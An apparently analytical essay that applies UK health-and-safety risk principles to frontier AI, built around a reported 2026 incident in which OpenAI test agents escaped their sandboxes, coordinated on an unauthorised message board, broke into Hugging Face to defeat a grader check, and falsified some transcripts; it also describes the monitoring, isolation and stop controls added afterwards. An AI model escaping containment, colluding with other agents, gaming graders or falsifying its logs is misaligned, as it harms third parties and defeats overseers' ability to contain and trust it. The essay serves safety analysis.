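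The developers' own findings are mostly precautionary. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology with ChatGPT agent that July, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

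The best experimental evidence suggests otherwise. In a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with practical biology, and found no significant uplift on their main measure. This counts against the claim that such models already let beginners do dangerous laboratory work, but the trial did not test trained biologists or later models.

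A sizeable effect can also fail to reach statistical significance if few people succeed at all. If 5 per cent of novices could finish a hard task using only the internet, and 10 per cent could with a model's help, a trial with 75 people in each group would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting that doubling.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber security, and OpenAI confirmed that classification in September. The threshold is based on what a model can do to computers rather than on how many people would die. A successful attack on a hospital network or a power grid could kill people, but most cyberattacks do not kill anyone.

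HSE's condition concerns potential harm, so it does not require a past disaster. The most capable models plausibly meet it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the case is weaker than for carbon dioxide, where HSE could calculate a lethal dose and at least a range of distances. Nobody appears to have made a comparable calculation for a frontier model, because the number of victims depends on what a person or another computer system does next.

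### Agents connected to tools

A model that only answers questions is a fairly simple system from the outside, but an agent, which uses a model to carry out tasks with other software, is not. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company gave agents in its research environment a command line, a programming language, a web browser and a way to install software. It also trained its models to work for long periods and to cooperate with other agents through an official tool.

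Each of these features is useful and looks harmless, but together they let agents working on separate tasks discover one another through a shared software service and begin to cooperate without permission. OpenAI thinks the habit probably came from training with the official tool. The case closely resembles HSE's warning that integrating systems can create risks that none of them has alone.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built for long tasks, which some staff were using internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before allowing limited use again.

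The research environment keeps changing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer as saying that thousands of researchers build, modify and test training environments that need many different resources. A chemical plant changes too, but its operator usually has time to review a change, such as a new pipe, before using it.

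HSE notes that integration can also reduce risk, as it can with frontier AI. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Complexity is therefore a reason to assess the whole system, which may turn out to be safer than the bare model.

### What the tests leave uncertain

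The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developer intends. During training, OpenAI therefore depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxing, which means running a model in an isolated computing environment. How well the monitoring works depends partly on whether the model's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do.

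The record of a test may also be unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. It found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its automated graders and monitors. Even on OpenAI's account, the agents being tested were trying to mislead the testers, a problem that does not arise in testing a pressure vessel.

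HSE sets two conditions for invoking the precautionary principle. There must be good reason to expect serious harm, and the science must be uncertain. Frontier AI easily meets the second condition, but whether it meets the first depends on the danger. Agents have escaped from their test environments, but the step from an escape to mass casualties is still hypothetical.

The uncertainty is also smaller for ordinary misbehaviour than for disasters, because developers can't measure the frequency of disasters by testing or by reviewing past runs. For misbehaviour, a developer can repeat a test thousands of times and count how often an agent tries to break out, and OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs for signs of misconduct.

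### New hazards and familiar ones made easier

Much of what people fear from frontier AI is that it could help more people cause harm in ways that were already possible. Nerve agents, dangerous pathogens and attacks on computer networks all existed before language models. If a model helps someone plan such an attack, it changes the likelihood of harm more than the kind of harm, and controls such as checking who buys dangerous materials still help.

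AI developers may still lack good practice for these familiar hazards. A laboratory that handles a pathogen follows strict containment rules, but those rules do not cover which questions an AI company's model should refuse. Carbon dioxide posed a similar problem, because industry knew the substance well but had not handled it in such quantities.

Agents that act against their developer's wishes are more plausibly new. METR reports that in the July incident, over 50 agents joined an unauthorised message board within hours of its first message. One began assigning work to the others, and some risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. Nobody had designed this organisation. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation.

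A sceptic could reply that the agents used familiar techniques. They used exposed passwords and software flaws, as human hackers do, and OpenAI itself writes that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Security engineers have also dealt with intelligent adversaries for decades, so a danger that looks for gaps in its own containment is new to chemical engineering but not to security.

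The reply is right about the techniques, but it overlooks that the attacker was an AI model. A company can usually keep human hackers out of its systems, whereas a frontier developer has to run many copies of a potential attacker inside its systems, and let them use tools, to learn what the model can do. Ordinary security practice covers part of that situation, and the rest needs the kind of first-principles assessment that ONR expects for novel risks.

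Hazards also become less novel over time. Before 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could foresee agents cooperating to escape a test. A developer can hardly argue this now, although the industry still has no settled standard for preventing such behaviour.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The July incident began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a shared internal service. They reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses in that service. There they found other people's exposed login details and used them to break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

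According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they broke into another company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could defeat one of its checks. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained them honestly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

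Warnings had been appearing for two months. In May, agents in training left notes for one another in the shared service, and some reached the internet; an internal team saw part of this. A security alert on 27 June led responders to a running test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

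According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

Most of what outsiders know about the controls comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's planned improvements, so nobody independent has confirmed OpenAI's account of them.

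### The five steps applied to the incident

HSE's procedure begins with a review of accident scenarios. OpenAI had planned for agents that made unauthorised network connections, and it chose controls that reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It does not seem to have planned for agents in separate tests pooling their discoveries. A review at the end of May could have added that scenario, because staff had by then seen the message board and the unauthorised internet access. But this information had not reached the leaders responsible for incidents, who still did not appreciate the significance of the messages in early July.

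The next step is to identify the relevant good practice. Separate sandboxes, an internal source of software, limits on outgoing traffic and alerts for suspicious activity are all recognisable security measures. An inspector could fairly have counted these in OpenAI's favour.

HSE then expects the operator to comply with good practice as far as it applies, and OpenAI fell short in places. Many tests used the same login for the shared service, which fits badly with the rule that each program should have only the access it needs. On 19 July, agents took control of one of OpenAI's machines through a publicly known flaw, though this did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. Existing good practice therefore already covered some of the failure, without a special standard for frontier AI.

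Ordinary practice would not have been enough, though. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work after the July crash, but the agents still escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about. The shared service was convenient but also a single point of failure, much like the stuck gauge that could defeat two safeguards at a petrol depot.

HSE prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it, which suggests that any further measures by OpenAI should have started with the impossible tasks. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI could have removed those most likely to be, or limited how long agents worked on them. It could also have left the tests switched off after 5 July until it understood how the agents had communicated, cut the models off from the internet completely, or had another model review their reasoning as they worked.

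OpenAI later adopted several measures of this kind:

| | Before the incident | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes with no direct internet access, linked to a shared software service | Virtual machines, separate network barriers around each sandbox and the whole cluster, and stored web pages in place of the live internet |
| Monitoring | Security alerts, with review of models' reasoning mainly for internal coding | Automated review of reasoning and actions in frontier training and tests |
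| Response | On-call staff judged whether to stop a test | A pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and a central system for stopping work |
| Justification | No requirement for a safety case | An approved safety case for all research work that uses agents |

The last step is to decide which measures were reasonably practicable. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the July activity through the new system, an alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay somewhat overstates the system's performance, since OpenAI built the system after studying this incident.

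A live incident on 20 September is better evidence. The isolation failed again when a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet despite the new restrictions. This time, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

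It is hard to call an extra fifth on the computing bill grossly disproportionate for a system that can give more than a day's warning. But HSE's test is mainly about harm to people, and the Hugging Face attack does not seem to have injured anyone. The relevant benefit is the chance of preventing a similar escape that reaches somewhere like a hospital, and nobody knows how large that chance is. A company's decision to adopt a measure afterwards also does not prove that the law would have required it beforehand.

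Cutting models off from the internet looked more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that the benefit justified the burden on a company acting alone. In October OpenAI announced a less burdensome version, in which models train on a large indexed store of web pages. InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier, so OpenAI was not acting alone.

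The new barriers will also have weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how teams of OpenAI's strongest models attacked the system and found routes out of virtual machines, onto the internet and between isolated tasks. These tests are useful because they are closer to a release experiment than to an argument on paper.

In November OpenAI added a central system for stopping research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This does not include the time people or monitors take to decide. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case. An HSE assessor would want to see independent test results and figures for false alarms, but OpenAI has published neither, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch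 for Risky AI Research*.

### Whether there is any good practice to exceed

An opponent could object that HSE's guidance assumes a recognised standard for operators to exceed, and that frontier AI has none. An inspector who demanded more would be making up rules as the work went on, or borrowing rules from another industry that don't fit AI. Something similar happened when nuclear inspectors applied Sizewell B's lifting limit to a completely different reactor. Developers also change their methods every few months, so a practice might be out of date before HSE had finished evaluating it.

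The objection is a good reason not to hold every company to one company's latest safeguards, but it doesn't justify asking for nothing. HSE's guidance already covers new technology for which no good practice exists, and HSE asked carbon dioxide pipeline operators for evidence without waiting for a finished standard.

The practice is also becoming more definite. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "aspirational" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult. OpenAI also approves its present safety cases itself, which is an important difference from HSE's safety cases.

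Academic proposals to use ALARP for AI go back further. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objected that the draft law would use a vague "state of the art" standard to set how much risk society should bear from high-risk AI. It proposed ALARP as a test that people already understood and that allowed judgements about cost and benefit. This argument fits frontier AI well. If all the leading developers used weak sandboxes, weak sandboxes would be the state of the art, but an ALARP test would still require them to ask what more they could do.

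### Deciding without accident frequencies

The lack of frequencies is a more serious difficulty, because without them a developer cannot calculate a proportion factor, and for the worst dangers it cannot put an upper bound on the harm either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering methods to frontier AI, observes that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. It suggests that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate.

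The calculation does not work if the harm is infinite, because any reduction in the harm's probability then has infinite value and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to take every conceivable precaution and could never run a model. ALARP avoids this result through limits set outside the calculation. The operator has to consider only reasonably foreseeable hazards, may use cautious best estimates, and has to take only measures that would reduce the risk.

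Capability thresholds can partly substitute for frequencies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) looked to industries such as aviation and nuclear power for ways to set limits directly on risk, but two years later developers still usually used capability thresholds. These thresholds resemble the quantities of dangerous substances that bring a site under COMAH. A site with a large store of chlorine needs a safety report even if nobody knows how often chlorine escapes. A developer can use this kind of threshold to decide when to do more, but not to judge whether it has done enough.

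Developers can also count near misses. OpenAI's agents or models reached the internet without permission at least three times between late May and late September 2026, or about nine times a year. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 such escapes would kill 20 people. The expected toll would be 0.18 deaths a year. At HSE's current value for preventing a death and a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to about £4.1 million a year on preventing escapes. If the chance were 1 in a million, the limit would be about £4,100.

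Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the calculation cannot determine how much to spend. It does separate the number of escapes, which a developer can measure, from the chance that an escape turns into a disaster, which it can only guess. Whatever that chance is, the developer can reduce the number of escapes and show that it has done so.

### Harm that depends on other people

One view is that misuse of frontier AI is a matter for the police, because a model that explains how to make a poison harms nobody unless someone decides to use the poison, whereas a chemical plant can kill its neighbours without anyone intending it. HSE does not expect duty holders to manage risks outside their control, and the law does not normally hold the author of a chemistry textbook responsible for a reader who poisons someone.

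This argument does not apply to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI set the tasks, ran the agents and owned the computers, and no outsider chose anything. The argument is much stronger against a duty to prevent every misuse by customers, and strongest once a developer has published a model's weights and cannot withdraw them.

A developer that runs its own service falls between these cases, because it keeps considerable influence over what customers do. ONR expects duty holders to assess foreseeable risks "within their control or influence", including risks from outside the undertaking, if they can act to reduce them. A nuclear operator has to consider events it does not cause, and by the same reasoning an AI company could have to look for customers who are plainly planning an attack. The duty would be to take reasonable precautions, so the company would not be in breach if a customer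 evaded them.

Some work on ALARP and AI already counts misuse. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines a model's risk as the expected harm from incorrect or misused outputs. But it deals with engineers deciding whether to use a complex model in safety-critical work, so the people who might misuse the outputs are mostly colleagues making mistakes. Extending the definition to determined criminals would need further argument.

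### The benefits that caution gives up

Fingleton's complaint about nuclear regulation also applies to AI. If safety measures delay a model that would speed up medical research, people may die as a result, and those deaths appear nowhere in the developer's assessment. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* warns that an overly pessimistic approach holds back technology that could benefit society, and its method compares a model's benefits with its risks. Dangerous tests also have benefits. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out which safeguards its models needed, and a company that stopped all such tests would know less about the models it released.

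HSE's test does not count the wider good an operator's product might do. Someone who thinks frontier AI will bring enormous benefits could reasonably consider that a defect.

But the objection applies mainly to measures that stop the work. Monitoring uses computing power and offline training takes effort to set up, but a developer can keep working with both in place. Even the 11-day halt in September was short compared with the time a chemical plant may lose to a major repair. A developer that refused measures like these because its model might cure diseases would need to show that the measures would significantly delay the cures.

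Holding back a finished model deprives the public of any benefits it would have brought in the meantime. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases, and it has withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost benefits or of the harm it expects to prevent, so an outsider cannot tell whether the delay is proportionate.
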